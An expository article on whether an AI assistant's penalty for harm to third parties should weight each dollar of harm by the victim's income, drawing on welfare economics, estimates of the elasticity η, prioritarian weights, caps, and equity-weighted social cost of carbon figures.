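# Equity weighting of harms to poorer or distant third parties in an AI assistant's objective

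## Weighting a harm by who bears it

Equity weighting is a method from welfare economics that gives more weight to a dollar of cost or benefit when it falls on a poorer person. Economists developed it to evaluate public projects and policies, such as roads and pollution rules, and a few governments use or allow it. Developers could also apply it to an AI assistant, a program built around a language model that answers a user's requests and can carry them out by ordering goods, booking travel or running part of a business. Those actions affect people outside the conversation. To account for them, a developer could subtract a penalty for harm to them from the assistant's objective, and would then have to decide whether a dollar of harm counts the same regardless of who bears it.

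### The penalty

A third party is anyone an assistant's action affects, other than its user or the business deploying it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, uses the similar term "non-user" for someone who does not operate the assistant but becomes involved because it handles information about them, senses a space they share, or reaches them through its outputs and actions.

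Most work on making AI systems do what people want has focused on one system and one person. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, objects that this leaves out harms to everybody else. An agent told to run an online business can serve its owner faithfully and still discriminate unfairly on price, or buy stock whose production does great environmental damage. The law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, has long recognised the related problem that delegation lets an enterprise grow and so increases the risks to the public.

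A simple remedy is to change what the assistant maximises. Let B be the money value of an action to the user, and let h₁, h₂ and so on be the money value of the harm to each third party. The assistant scores the action as

score = B − (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

and acts only if the score is above zero. The sum in brackets is the penalty. An equity weight is a multiplier w on each person's harm, larger for people with lower incomes, which turns the score into

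score = B − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ).

In practice each h would have to be an expected value, since an assistant can only estimate what its action will do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) breaks expected harm into the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and the propagation of the error, and sums over every party the action reaches. Software differs most from a human employee in propagation. An agent that misreads a page keeps placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, while a clerk would place only one.

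Many of the harms in such a sum would be diffuse, meaning that each person's share is tiny, though the total may be large. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for its other users. Each may lose no more than a few seconds. Rising electricity bills are a slower example. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. No single request to an assistant raises a household's bill noticeably.

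Most ordinary safeguards miss thin harms. No victim loses enough to complain or sue, and a rule against noticeably harming anyone would allow every one of these actions. A penalty that adds up the shares does count them, but only if the shares are known, and sometimes they depend on what other agents are doing. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of one language model draw on a shared energy supply that recovers under moderate use and degrades when withdrawals outrun renewal. A withdrawal that is harmless when demand is low can do considerable damage when demand is high. The h in the formula then depends on the whole situation, and an assistant that sees only its own order will tend to get it wrong.

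### How a harm gets a price

To subtract a harm from a benefit, the assistant needs to measure both in the same unit. Economists usually use money, and value each by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get the benefit or avoid the harm. They estimate this from surveys or from market prices, such as how much less houses sell for where forest fires are likely.

How much people would pay to avoid a harm depends on how much money they have. Suppose smoke gives two people the same week of coughing, and each would give up one per cent of a year's income to avoid it. The one who earns $50,000 would pay $500 and the one who earns $5,000 would pay $50. Adding up these amounts counts the poorer person's injury at a tenth of the richer person's, though the harm is the same. *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024) explains that money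 estimates of climate damage are generally lower for low-income groups because their means limit what they can offer. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a report from the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, treats this as a bias that weights are meant to correct.

The size of the bias depends on what is being valued. The OECD chapter *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* compares two American studies. In a Colorado survey about keeping more water in a river, the benefits did not differ much between richer and poorer respondents. In Los Angeles, where researchers estimated the value of fire prevention from house prices, the gains went disproportionately to owners with higher incomes.

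Some harms are direct losses of money, such as a higher electricity bill. Willingness to pay does not understate these, because anyone would pay up to $27 to avoid losing $27. The case for weighting them must rest on the separate claim that $27 matters more to a person who has little. Prest and colleagues therefore distinguish the two reasons for weighting. An assistant's penalty would include both monetary and non-monetary harms.

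Once every effect has a price, conventional analysis adds the prices up. The justification is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, under which a change is good if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In the OECD's example, an environmental project brings R a gain of €200 and costs P €100. R could compensate P in full and still be €100 ahead, so the project passes. Because the test gives a euro the same weight whoever gains or loses it, the project passes even if P is poor, R is rich and no money changes hands.

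Prest and colleagues observe that actual compensation is rare in public policy, and it would be rarer still for diffuse harms from an assistant. The assistant would have to find thousands of strangers and send each of them a cent, and each transfer would cost far more than a cent. In these cases, nobody could sensibly pay the compensation that is supposed to make the test acceptable.

### A $100 benefit and a $20 harm

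An assistant might save its user, a shopkeeper, $100 by ordering from a supplier that burns dirtier fuel. The extra smoke would drift over a town of 2,000 people who each earn $5,000 a year and cause each of them one cent of harm, or $20 in total.

Without weights, the score is 100 − 20 = 80, and the assistant places the order. The shopkeeper could fully compensate the townspeople and keep $80, so the order also passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If each dollar the townspeople lose counts ten times and the shopkeeper's $100 stays at face value, the harm becomes $200, the score falls to −100, and the assistant does not place the order. The weight of ten is illustrative, but the simplest weighting formula also gives that weight to people with a tenth of the reference income, which is the income at which the weight equals one.

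The decision changes at a weight of five, where the weighted harm is exactly $100. The OECD recommends this kind of calculation as a halfway step, because an analyst can judge whether the true weight is likely to lie above or below the tipping point without choosing a weight. (In the example of R and P, the tipping point is two.) But judging whether five is too high for people on $5,000 a year still requires some independent idea of what the weight should be.

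If the $20 came from willingness to pay, the same smoke would count for more over a richer town. In a town of 2,000 people who earn $50,000, each would pay ten cents to avoid it, assuming again that people would give up the same share of income. The harm would be valued at $200, and even an assistant without weights would decline. Offered two suppliers, one upwind of each town, that assistant would pick the one whose smoke reaches the poorer people, though nobody had instructed it to favour the richer ones. With a weight of ten on the poorer town and one on the richer, the smoke counts for $200 in either place.

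A defender of unweighted prices can reply that the cent is the townspeople's own valuation, and that if someone offered them two cents each to put up with the smoke, they might gladly take it and buy something they need more than clean air. That is a good argument if the assistant pays them, but a much weaker one if it keeps the whole $100 for its user and leaves the town with the smoke.

Equity weights are best known for their use in the social cost of carbon, the estimated money value of the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Most of the welfare loss falls on people outside the United States, most of whom have incomes below the American median, so weights set relative to that median can make the estimate several times larger.

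### The question, and the answer of one

Should an assistant's penalty for harm to third parties depend on the income or vulnerability of the people harmed?

Equity weighting is different from how much the assistant should care about third parties in general. If a designer multiplied every outsider's harm by ten, rich and poor alike, the assistant would decline the shopkeeper's order for a reason unrelated to equity. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) includes both kinds of weight in one design. Its software agent earns reward for its own task and further reward according to how well others will be able to do afterwards. A "caring coefficient" sets how much the others count in total, and at zero the agent ignores them. A further version gives each of the others a separate coefficient, which is formally the same as a weight on each person's harm. The experiments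 took place in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares, where agents fetch tools and materials to build boxes and bird houses, and where an agent that holds on to a tool keeps the others from their work. The agents have no incomes, and the designer picks the coefficients by hand.

Numerical equity weights in assistants have come no closer to use than research of this sort, and no laboratory is known to have put one into a product. In *Claude’s Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer cultivated judgment to fixed decision procedures. Proposals to score harm numerically also tend to leave the weights open. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) models an AI system as a genie that, before granting a wish, estimates the harm of each possible action on four scales and over several time spans, and compares the result with the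 harm of doing nothing. The design leaves the weight of each kind of harm to be worked out from a community's values.

A developer who builds a penalty for harm to third parties cannot avoid weighting the people harmed, because leaving the weights out sets each of them to one. The OECD writes conventional cost-benefit analysis for two people as a weighted sum in which both weights equal one. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make the same point about learning algorithms. Maximising a plain average implies a position on how value should be distributed, even if the average looks neutral.

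A weight of one expresses a different position depending on whether the system averages wellbeing or dollars. Rosenfeld and Xu apply their weights to wellbeing, where a weight of one is the utilitarian view that equal gains in wellbeing count equally, whoever receives them. The assistant's penalty is in dollars, so a weight of one treats a dollar lost by someone on $5,000 a year as no worse than a dollar lost by someone on $500,000. A utilitarian who thinks that the poorer person loses more wellbeing would reject it. *Benefit–cost analysis and distributional weights*, an overview of the field, reports an established scholarly tradition of rejecting equal weights on dollars and describes weights in inverse proportion to income. Economists still argue over how to derive the weights, but *Right numeraire or the just weights* points out that all the main current methods give the worse off more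 weight than an unweighted sum does.

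## The case for counting a poor person's dollar more

Suppose a policy benefits a corporate lawyer by $100 and costs a custodian $90. In an unweighted analysis, the net benefit is $10. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) expect many people to find it repugnant to treat that $10 as even a rough measure of society's gain, because the $90 probably meant more to the custodian than the $100 did to the lawyer.

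The argument behind that reaction has four premises, each of which has critics. An action should be judged by how it affects people's wellbeing. An extra dollar adds less wellbeing to a richer person than to a poorer one. One person's gain in wellbeing can meaningfully be compared with another person's loss. And the people who gain from an action rarely compensate those who lose. If all four are true, anyone who adds up costs and benefits should first convert the dollars into wellbeing.

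### Wellbeing, money and other minds

Some defenders of unweighted sums want to measure efficiency rather than wellbeing, and they expect everyone to come out ahead in the long run because some decisions will favour the rich and others the poor. Acland and Greenberg answer that the decisions will not even out. If one policy helps the rich and harms the poor, and another does the reverse with the same gain and loss in wellbeing, an unweighted sum ranks the first policy higher, because the same change in wellbeing is worth more dollars to a rich person. This bias is present in every decision, so it accumulates, and an assistant that made millions of small choices would repeat it each time.

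Other critics accept that wellbeing matters but think other things matter too. A developer can agree and still use weights, because the penalty only has to measure harm and a separate rule can prohibit fraud. It is less clear what wellbeing is. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) lists three accounts: getting what one prefers, having certain goods or capabilities, and the felt quality of one's experience. Money plausibly has diminishing returns on all three.

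The usual argument for diminishing returns compares what the same sum would buy for people with different incomes. Acland and Greenberg suggest that another $100 a month might give an American living on $10,000 a year three meals a day instead of two, while for someone on $100,000 it would more likely pay for one nice evening out. Hammitt objects that no objective method can establish that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, because people's choices reveal which of two outcomes they prefer but not how strongly. That makes the premise a judgement, though the example suggests it is an easy one. His objection is a bigger problem for estimates of how fast the value of money falls as income rises.

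Comparing one person's wellbeing with another's is the step that economists have resisted longest. The British economist Lionel Robbins did most to turn them against it. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes him as believing that every mind is totally inscrutable to others. *Values in Economic Science* traces his influence on the "New Welfare Economics", which emerged in 1939 and dropped comparisons of utility between people. The Kaldor-Hicks test replaced them because an analyst can apply it without knowing how much the winners or losers care.

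Robbins was milder than his reputation. He doubted that comparing utility between people was science, but he did not conclude that governments should avoid doing it. He wrote his 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, to show that the practical implications of the dispute were slight. He called his own approach to politics "provisional utilitarianism" and found most political calculations that do not treat people as if they were equal "morally revolting". Mises Wire quotes this passage, although its own writer describes the stricter view that economists must ban such comparisons.

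The doubt is hard to answer for any two particular people. Acland and Greenberg imagine two anglers with the same income, tastes and willingness to pay for a fishing trip, one of whom enjoys it more. Asking them to rate the day out of ten would not help, because a six may mean different things to each. Acland and Greenberg offer no solution, but argue that weighting by income does not need one, because it compares groups and only requires that easily pleased people be about as common in one income group as in another. Nobody can test that assumption, because a test would need the missing measure of wellbeing.

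The assumption is safest for diffuse harms. Smoke over a town of 2,000 people reaches both cheerful and gloomy residents, so the differences between them should roughly cancel. The assumption is weaker when a single identifiable person bears the loss. It would fail if poverty changed how much people get out of a dollar for reasons other than having fewer dollars.

An assistant that must either place the order or not cannot avoid comparing people. Arnold Harberger, an economist who rejected distributional weights, remarked in 1978 that his colleagues avoid such comparisons where possible but usually make them when they have to.

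The last premise, that compensation is rare, is the least disputed as a matter of fact. But someone who only wants to know whether the winners *could* compensate the losers should leave the weights out. Weights change the amounts that people would pay or accept, and those amounts are what the test compares. Acland and Greenberg concede this. Their point is that passing the test does not show that wellbeing has risen. (Economists who expect taxes and benefits to do the compensating have a different objection, about who should redistribute and not about what a dollar is worth.)

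### From a utility function to a weight

Turning the argument into a number requires a formula for how wellbeing depends on income. Nearly all work on weights uses the same one:

u(y) = y^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(y) = ln y when η = 1.

Here y is a person's income and u is their wellbeing, which economists call utility. The constant η is the elasticity of marginal utility: when income rises by one per cent, the value of the next dollar falls by about η per cent. That value is the slope of the function,

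u′(y) = y^(−η).

The slope means nothing by itself, because wellbeing has no natural unit. Doubling every u would describe the same person equally well and would double every slope. The solution is to divide by the slope at a reference income r, so that the unit cancels:

weight = u′(y) / u′(r) = (y / r)^(−η).

People with incomes above the reference income, r, have weights below one. Acland and Greenberg set r at the median and interpret a weighted sum as the total that people would be willing to pay if everyone had the median income.

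| Income as a share of the reference | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| One third | 3 | 4.7 | 9 |
| One twentieth | 20 | 66 | 400 |

When η is 1, losing one per cent of income is equally bad for everyone. When η is 2, the same percentage loss is twice as bad for someone with half the income. The choice of η matters moderately for people somewhat below the reference income and far more for the very poor.

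The choice of η may not matter to a particular decision. In the shopkeeper's case, the townspeople earned $5,000, and the order stopped being worthwhile once their harm counted five times as much. If the reference income is $50,000, their weight is 10, 25 or 100 for the three values of η in the table. All three weights are above five, so the assistant declines in each case, as it would for any η above about 0.7.

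The formula uses the slope of the utility curve at a person's current income, so it is accurate only if the harm is too small to change that slope much. If someone on $5,000 loses a cent, with η at 1, the error is about one part in a million. If the same person loses $4,000, the weight of 10 values the loss at $40,000, but the actual fall in utility is worth about $80,000 at the reference income, because each dollar lost makes the next one matter more. With η at 2, the two figures are $400,000 and $2 million. As the loss approaches the person's whole income, the true figure grows without limit.

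Hammitt notes that for large changes, the weight has to reflect the average slope over the whole interval. An assistant could therefore use the simple weight for a whiff of smoke or a slower website, but it should compute the fall in utility directly for an eviction or a lost job. Small harms can also become ruinous when repeated. If assistants together cost the same person a cent a thousand times a day, that person loses $3,650 a year. Each assistant would treat its own harm as trivial and apply the weight for an income the person no longer has.

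### How economists estimate η

Economists infer η from several kinds of evidence, and each kind needs an assumption to connect it to wellbeing.

The most intuitive evidence comes from choices about risk. Someone on $50,000 whose η is 1 would be barely willing to accept an even chance of ending up with $100,000 or $25,000. If their η is 2, they would accept only if the worse outcome were at least about $33,000. According to *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2017), estimates of η from such choices often fall between 0.5 and 3.

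Studies of saving measure how much people shift their spending between years when interest rates change. People with a high η dislike uneven spending, so they shift little.

A third way to estimate η is from income tax rates, assuming that governments set them so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of wellbeing. A flat percentage would do that when η is 1, and rates that rise with income imply a higher η. But a government may tax the rich more because it gives priority to the poor, or less because it fears that higher taxes would make the rich work less. Hammitt points out that either motive distorts the estimate.

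Estimates based on life-satisfaction surveys don't rely on behaviour, but they assume that the step from five to six on a ten-point scale means as much as the step from eight to nine, and that each step means the same to everybody. Another approach assumes that some good, such as a small improvement in one's chance of survival, adds equally to everyone's wellbeing, and works backwards from what people would pay for it. If people at every income would pay one per cent of their income to avoid a week of coughing, and the week is equally bad for all of them, η is exactly 1.

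Researchers have also asked about 200 economic experts for their judgement, though experts who know the literature may largely be repeating it.

Acland and Greenberg pooled 1,727 estimates from 158 studies and found a mean of 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.04. Groom and Maddison (2015), in *Non-Identical Quadruplets*, combined four methods for the United Kingdom and arrived at 1.5. Acland and Greenberg consider the range narrow enough to be the basis of a consensus, which is somewhat optimistic because the interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual studies differ far more. Most of the pooled estimates also come from one method, the study of saving, and the studies since 2000 average only about 1.1.

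The most recent meta-analysis, *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), also favours lower numbers. It collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to saving. Publication bias had made the reported estimates systematically too large. After correcting for it, the working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, puts the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. A designer who wanted a single figure from this literature would probably choose one between 1 and 2, and could defend the lower end.

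Hammitt thinks that figures drawn from choices about risk and saving rest on a logical mistake. The person in the earlier example is indifferent between a certain $50,000 and an even chance of $100,000 or $25,000. Perhaps falling to $25,000 would reduce their wellbeing by exactly as much as rising to $100,000 would increase it. Or perhaps each extra dollar adds the same amount of wellbeing, and they simply dislike gambling with money. Both explanations fit the choice, but a weight based on it is right only under the first, where income has diminishing returns. Saving has the same problem, since people may like smooth spending for its own sake.

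Analysts can rule out the second possibility only by assuming that people are neutral about risk to their own wellbeing, which economists call the Bernoulli assumption. The legal scholar Matthew Adler and the philosopher John Broome both defend a version of it. Acland and Greenberg treat η as a technical quantity that analysts can estimate without making moral judgements. Hammitt's argument seems to defeat that claim, or at least to show that it depends on a philosophical assumption that no data can test. The argument does not favour a weight of one, however, because choosing equal weights also requires a judgement. Hammitt concludes that people have to choose weights deliberately, with the evidence as a guide.

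### One number for three attitudes

A separate objection is that a single constant, η, represents three different attitudes. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016) explain in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* that the standard model uses it for people's aversion to risk, society's aversion to inequality between earlier and later years, and society's aversion to inequality between people alive at the same time. They see no theoretical reason why these attitudes should be equally strong. Yet an economist who raises η to match observed interest rates also raises the weight on the poor, whether or not that was intended.

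Their remedy is to calculate in two stages, each with its own constant. The first stage finds, for a single date, the level of consumption that would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution if every region had it. A constant γ sets the aversion to inequality at this stage. If one person has $5,000 and another has $50,000, the equally good level is their average, $27,500, when γ is 0, about $19,200 when γ is 0.7, and about $15,800 when γ is 1. The second stage adds up these levels over time, with η setting the aversion to inequality between years. Setting γ equal to η gives the standard model. Their analysis does not cover risk.

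Anthoff and Emmerling choose an exponent of 1.5 for inequality over time and 0.7 for inequality between regions, so equity weighting raises carbon prices less than earlier studies had found. The exponent of 0.7 greatly reduces the weights themselves. People at a half, a third and a twentieth of the reference income have weights of 1.6, 2.2 and 8.1. The townspeople, at a tenth of the reference income, have a weight of 5.01, which makes the shopkeeper's order almost exactly a toss-up.

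An assistant's penalty mostly concerns people who are alive now, so its constant should be the one for inequality between people. The average of 1.61 is dominated by evidence from saving, which concerns inequality over time. This is a good reason to doubt that 1.61 is the right value.

The evidence for 0.7 also has a weakness, because part of it comes from how much rich countries give in development aid. Aid budgets reflect how much a dollar matters to a poor person, but they also reflect how little voters care about foreigners. A measure of the harm to the person who suffers it should not depend on how much voters care about that person.

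Surveys that ask people the different questions directly confirm that the answers differ, but the order varies between studies. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* used hypothetical choices to estimate several kinds of curvature, including one based on how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. The median values ranged from 0.6 to 13.2. Curvature was greatest for choices involving altruism, followed by choices about risk. By contrast, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, found that people were more averse to inequality in society's life satisfaction than to risk in their own. The results may differ because the first study asked about money and the second about life satisfaction.

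### Priority for the worse off

So far the argument has been utilitarian, giving a poor person's dollar extra weight only because it does more good. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in wellbeing matters more, in itself, the worse off its recipient is. It provides a second reason for the extra weight, which would hold even if money had no diminishing returns.

Adler and colleagues build the view into a formula. Instead of adding up people's wellbeing, they first pass each person's wellbeing through a function that rises ever more slowly, and then add the results. A weight on dollars then has two factors:

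weight = (v(r) / v(y))^p × (y / r)^(−η),

where v is wellbeing measured from a zero point and p is the strength of the priority. They place the zero at an income of $500 a year, roughly the level of extreme poverty. With η and p both at 1, someone on $50,000 has exactly twice the wellbeing of someone on $5,000. The poorer person's dollar counts ten times because it does ten times as much good, and then twice over because of priority, so the weight is 20.

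Adler and colleagues use a thought experiment about leaky transfers to help people decide how large p should be. A policy takes some wellbeing from one person and gives it to another who has half as much wellbeing, but part of it is lost on the way. People choose p by deciding how much can be lost before the transfer stops being worth making. A utilitarian accepts no loss. With p at 1, up to half can be lost, and with p at 2, up to three quarters.

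The British public seems to want some priority, but less than that. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,068 adults on how important an extra unit of wellbeing is for people starting from different levels. The answers fit a p of 0.48, which means a gain counts about 1.4 times as much for someone with half the wellbeing, and a transfer to them could lose up to 28 per cent and still be worthwhile. Cooper and colleagues found that such preferences were unrelated to people's politics, which may matter to a company that worries about looking partisan.

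Prioritarian weights need stronger assumptions than utilitarian ones. Hammitt notes that a utilitarian has to compare only changes in people's wellbeing, while a prioritarian must also compare levels, to judge who is better off. Robbins's doubt applies to both comparisons. Choosing the zero point is also a moral decision, and it has large effects because the priority grows without limit as income falls towards that point. A utilitarian will also object that the view sometimes prefers a smaller benefit to a larger one merely because of who receives it.

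Acland and Greenberg also oppose adding priority to the weights, for the practical reason that a single score hides the trade-off between total wellbeing and equality. They call weights for diminishing returns "utility-weights" and keep the name "equity-weights" for the additional priority. In their example, one policy raises the wellbeing of the wealthy by 100 units and lowers that of the poor by 25, while another lowers the wellbeing of the wealthy by 100 and raises that of the poor by 75. If the wellbeing of the poor counts double, both policies score 50. A politician who saw only that score could not tell that the first policy raises total wellbeing and widens the gap, while the second lowers total wellbeing and narrows the gap. Acland and Greenberg would rather give decision-makers separate figures for wellbeing and equality and leave the trade-off to them.

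That advice is sensible for a report to a minister but fits an assistant less well, because nobody will read separate figures before the assistant orders a shopkeeper's stock. The developer has to combine the two considerations in advance, and leaving priority out amounts to setting p at zero. The sharp distinction between the two kinds of weight also depends on η being a matter of measurement, which Hammitt disputes.

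Whichever view a developer prefers, the weights need to come from a consistent function. Adler's overview *Cost benefit analysis and distributional weights* presents weighting as a workable way to apply such a function. According to a 2024 result by Sher, which Hammitt cites, weights that are instead based on whatever attributes seem deserving can rank policy A above B, B above C, and C above A.

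### Very large weights, and caps on them

The weights become startlingly large at the bottom of the income scale. With η at 2, a one-cent loss to a person on a twentieth of the reference income outweighs a $3.99 gain to someone at the reference income. The economist Spencer Banzhaf points out that the same η makes a person on $10,000 count a hundred times as much as a person on $100,000, and critics take such ratios as proof that something has gone wrong. Acland and Greenberg reply that the critics underestimate the poverty involved. If the choice is between a daily meal and a monthly evening out, a ratio of a hundred might not be so unreasonable.

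Acland is more cautious in the later Equitable Growth report, which he wrote alone. It warns of a "tyranny of the poor", in which effects on people with very low incomes swamp effects on everybody else and discredit the whole method. He therefore caps the weights at 5 for the poor and 0.2 for the rich. After taxes and benefits, and with an adjustment for household size, the caps apply below about $14,000 and above about $140,000, and roughly 85 per cent of American households lie in between. (The two incomes are a factor of ten apart and the two weights a factor of 25, which fits an η of about 1.4.)

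His reasons are that academics know little about the value of a dollar outside that range, and that analysts need to agree on some limit so their results can be compared. He acknowledges that these particular limits are arbitrary and sometimes change the result noticeably.

A cap would make a difference in the shopkeeper's case. A cap of five brings the townspeople's harm to exactly $100 and the score to zero, so the assistant still declines, but it would agree if the benefit to the shopkeeper were slightly larger.

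Caps also help an assistant because it would usually be guessing people's incomes. If η is 2 and the assistant underestimates someone's income by half, it quadruples their weight. For someone at a twentieth of the reference income, that mistake raises the weight from 400 to 1,600, whereas a cap of 5 would keep it at 5 in both cases.

The drawback of a cap is that it ignores differences among the poor. Taken literally, it implies that a dollar means no more to someone on $1,000 a year than to someone on $14,000, which is hard to believe. This affects few households in the United States but a great many people worldwide. Anthoff and Emmerling give output per head in 2014 as about $51,000 in the United States, $7,700 in the region that includes China and $2,800 in sub-Saharan Africa. If the American figure is the reference income and η is 1.4, the average person's weight is 14 in the Chinese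 region and 57 in sub-Saharan Africa. Under Acland's cap both have a weight of 5, so an assistant would have no reason to steer a harm away from the poorer person.

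## Equity weights in the social cost of carbon and in government rules

Climate economists have used equity weights since the 1990s, and their estimates are the best evidence of how much weighting can change the price put on a harm spread across many people. Carbon dioxide mixes into the atmosphere and affects every country, wherever it is emitted. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that one more tonne does $190 of damage, or a few millionths of a cent for each person alive.

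### How the weights reached climate economics

Equity weighting came from cost-benefit analysis, where Little and Mirrlees had written about distributional weights in the 1970s. Azar and Sterner applied it to climate change in 1996. They multiplied the present value of each region's damage by a weight based on that region's current income. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol showed in 2009 that the resulting dollar figure depends on whose income serves as the reference, so two weighted estimates are comparable only if they use the same reference income.

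By 2011, the teams behind the three main cost-benefit models of climate change had all published equity-weighted estimates of the social cost of carbon. Anthoff and Emmerling note that the British government chose an equity-weighted estimate when it began using a social cost of carbon in regulation in the early 2000s.

The standard calculation adds up the damage from one extra tonne over every country and every future year:

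social cost of carbon = sum of D × (r / y)^η × (1 + ρ)^(−t)

D is the damage in a given country t years from now, y is that country's income in that year, and r is the reference income today. The middle factor is the equity weight from the previous section, except that y can now be a future income. The last factor contains ρ, the pure rate of time preference, which discounts future wellbeing only because it comes later. If ρ is 1 per cent, wellbeing sixty years from now counts for 55 per cent as much as wellbeing today.

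An unweighted estimate still gives less weight to a dollar in the future because people will probably be richer by then, but it gives a dollar in the same year equal weight in rich and poor countries.

### An eightfold increase

Prest and colleagues used GIVE, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, to calculate the effect of equity weighting. GIVE is one of the three models behind the EPA's $190 estimate. It starts from projections of population and economic growth, derives a path of emissions, and uses a climate module to calculate temperatures and sea levels. It then prices four kinds of damage and converts the total to a present value. The model repeats this many times with different assumptions because most of the inputs are uncertain. Eser, Matthey and Bünger (2025) report in *Handbuch Umweltkosten*, the German environment agency's handbook of environmental costs, that without weights,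 deaths from heat make up 49 per cent of the damage, losses in agriculture 45 per cent, energy use in buildings about 5 per cent and sea-level rise 1 per cent.

Prest and colleagues gave each country one weight and used the American median income as the reference, following guidance that the US government issued in 2023. For a policy that affects only Americans, half the population would have weights above one and half below, and the effects would partly cancel. Worldwide they hardly cancel, because the American median is above the 90th percentile of the global income distribution, so more than nine people in ten have a weight above one.

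| η | Weighted estimate as a multiple of the unweighted one | Income that would have this weight, as a share of the US median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 | 25% |
| 1.4 | nearly 8 | 23% |
| 1.5 | about 10 | 22% |
| 2 | more than 25 | under 20% |

The multiple is effectively the average weight across all the damage, and the last column shows the corresponding income. At the American government's suggested η of 1.4, weighting changes the estimate as much as if all the damage fell on people with a little under a quarter of the US median income. This income falls as η rises because the poorest countries increasingly dominate the average.

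With an η of 1.4, the weighted social cost of carbon is more than $1,300 a tonne if ρ is 0.1 per cent and $400 if ρ is 1.5 per cent. The lower rate comes from the Stern Review, a British government report of 2006, which justified it by the small chance that humanity will no longer exist when the damage occurs.

These differences would change what an assistant does. Suppose the shopkeeper's assistant can save $600 by choosing a supplier whose goods cause one more tonne of emissions. It would place the order if it valued the harm from that tonne at the EPA's $190 or at $400, but not at $1,300. The decision depends heavily on whether the assistant uses equity weights, but also on the rate of time preference, which is unrelated to anyone's income.

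### A comparison to avoid

The $1,300 figure and the official $190 differ in discounting as well as equity weighting, so the gap between them can't be attributed to equity weighting alone. For the same reason, their ratio of about seven doesn't confirm the factor of eight, though the two numbers are close.

The eightfold ratio comes from a cleaner comparison, in which Prest and colleagues ran the model twice with the same η and ρ, once with the weights and once with every weight set to one. If weighting multiplies the estimate by nearly eight, to a little over $1,300, the matching unweighted figure must be around $170. The ratio is almost the same at a ρ of 1.5 per cent, so the unweighted figure matching the $400 must be only a little over $50. Someone who compared that $400 with the official $190 would wrongly conclude that weighting only doubles the social cost of carbon.

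As η rises, the weighted dollar estimate first falls and then rises, because a higher η has two opposing effects. It gives more weight to damage to poor people, which raises the estimate. It also gives less weight to damage to people in the future, most of whom are richer in the model than people are now, which lowers the estimate.

A simple example, leaving out risk and time preference, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an extra tonne causes $90 of damage to people far in the future who have four times the reference income, and $10 of damage to people who have a quarter of it. With η at 0, the total is $100. With η at 1, the first group's damage counts as $22.50 and the second group's as $40, for a total of $62.50. With η at 2, the amounts are about $6 and $160, for a total of about $166. As η rises, the total first falls because the first group's weighted damage shrinks by more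 than the second group's grows, then rises because the second group's grows by more than the first group's shrinks.

The ratio in the table has no such dip, because both runs discount the future in the same way and differ only in the weights between countries. The ratio is therefore more useful for an assistant's penalty on present harms. The U-shape matters for harms that last for decades, because a developer who raises η to protect today's poor may lower the total penalty.

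### Why other estimates differ

Anthoff and Emmerling's central estimate is that equity weighting raises the social cost of carbon by a factor of about 2.5 from an American perspective, less than a third of the increase that Prest and colleagues found. Anthoff and Emmerling used two older models, FUND and RICE, and an exponent of 0.7 for inequality between regions, half the 1.4 in the American guidance.

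The exponent seems to explain most of the gap. With an exponent of 0.7, a weight of 2.5 corresponds to about 27 per cent of the reference income, compared with 23 per cent for GIVE. The models are different and the comparison is rough, but the two studies appear to have similar estimates of how poor the victims of climate change are. They differ on how much more a dollar matters to those victims, the question about η that the previous section left open.

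Estimates also vary with how finely a model divides the world. Many climate models have only 10 to 16 regions and treat everyone in a region as having the average income. Anthoff and Emmerling call this grouping largely arbitrary. GIVE calculates most kinds of damage by country, but its agricultural losses, nearly half of the unweighted total, are available only for 16 regions.

Finer data usually raise a weighted estimate because the weight rises faster and faster as income falls. In a region where half the people have $5,000 and half have $15,000, the average income is $10,000. If the reference income is $50,000 and η is 1.4, the weight is 9.5 at the average income, 25.1 for the poorer half and 5.4 for the richer half. If both halves lose the same number of dollars, the average weight is 15.3, so a model that uses only the regional average underestimates the weighted damage by more than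 a third.

Finer data usually raise the estimate, but not always, because richer people often have more to lose. If losses in that region are proportional to income, three quarters of the damage falls on the richer half, and the average weight is 10.3, only slightly above 9.5. With η at 1, the finer data would make no difference, and with η at 0.7, they would lower the estimate a little. Prest and colleagues expect that weighting within countries would probably increase their figure, which is reasonable at an η of 1.4 but less certain at lower values.

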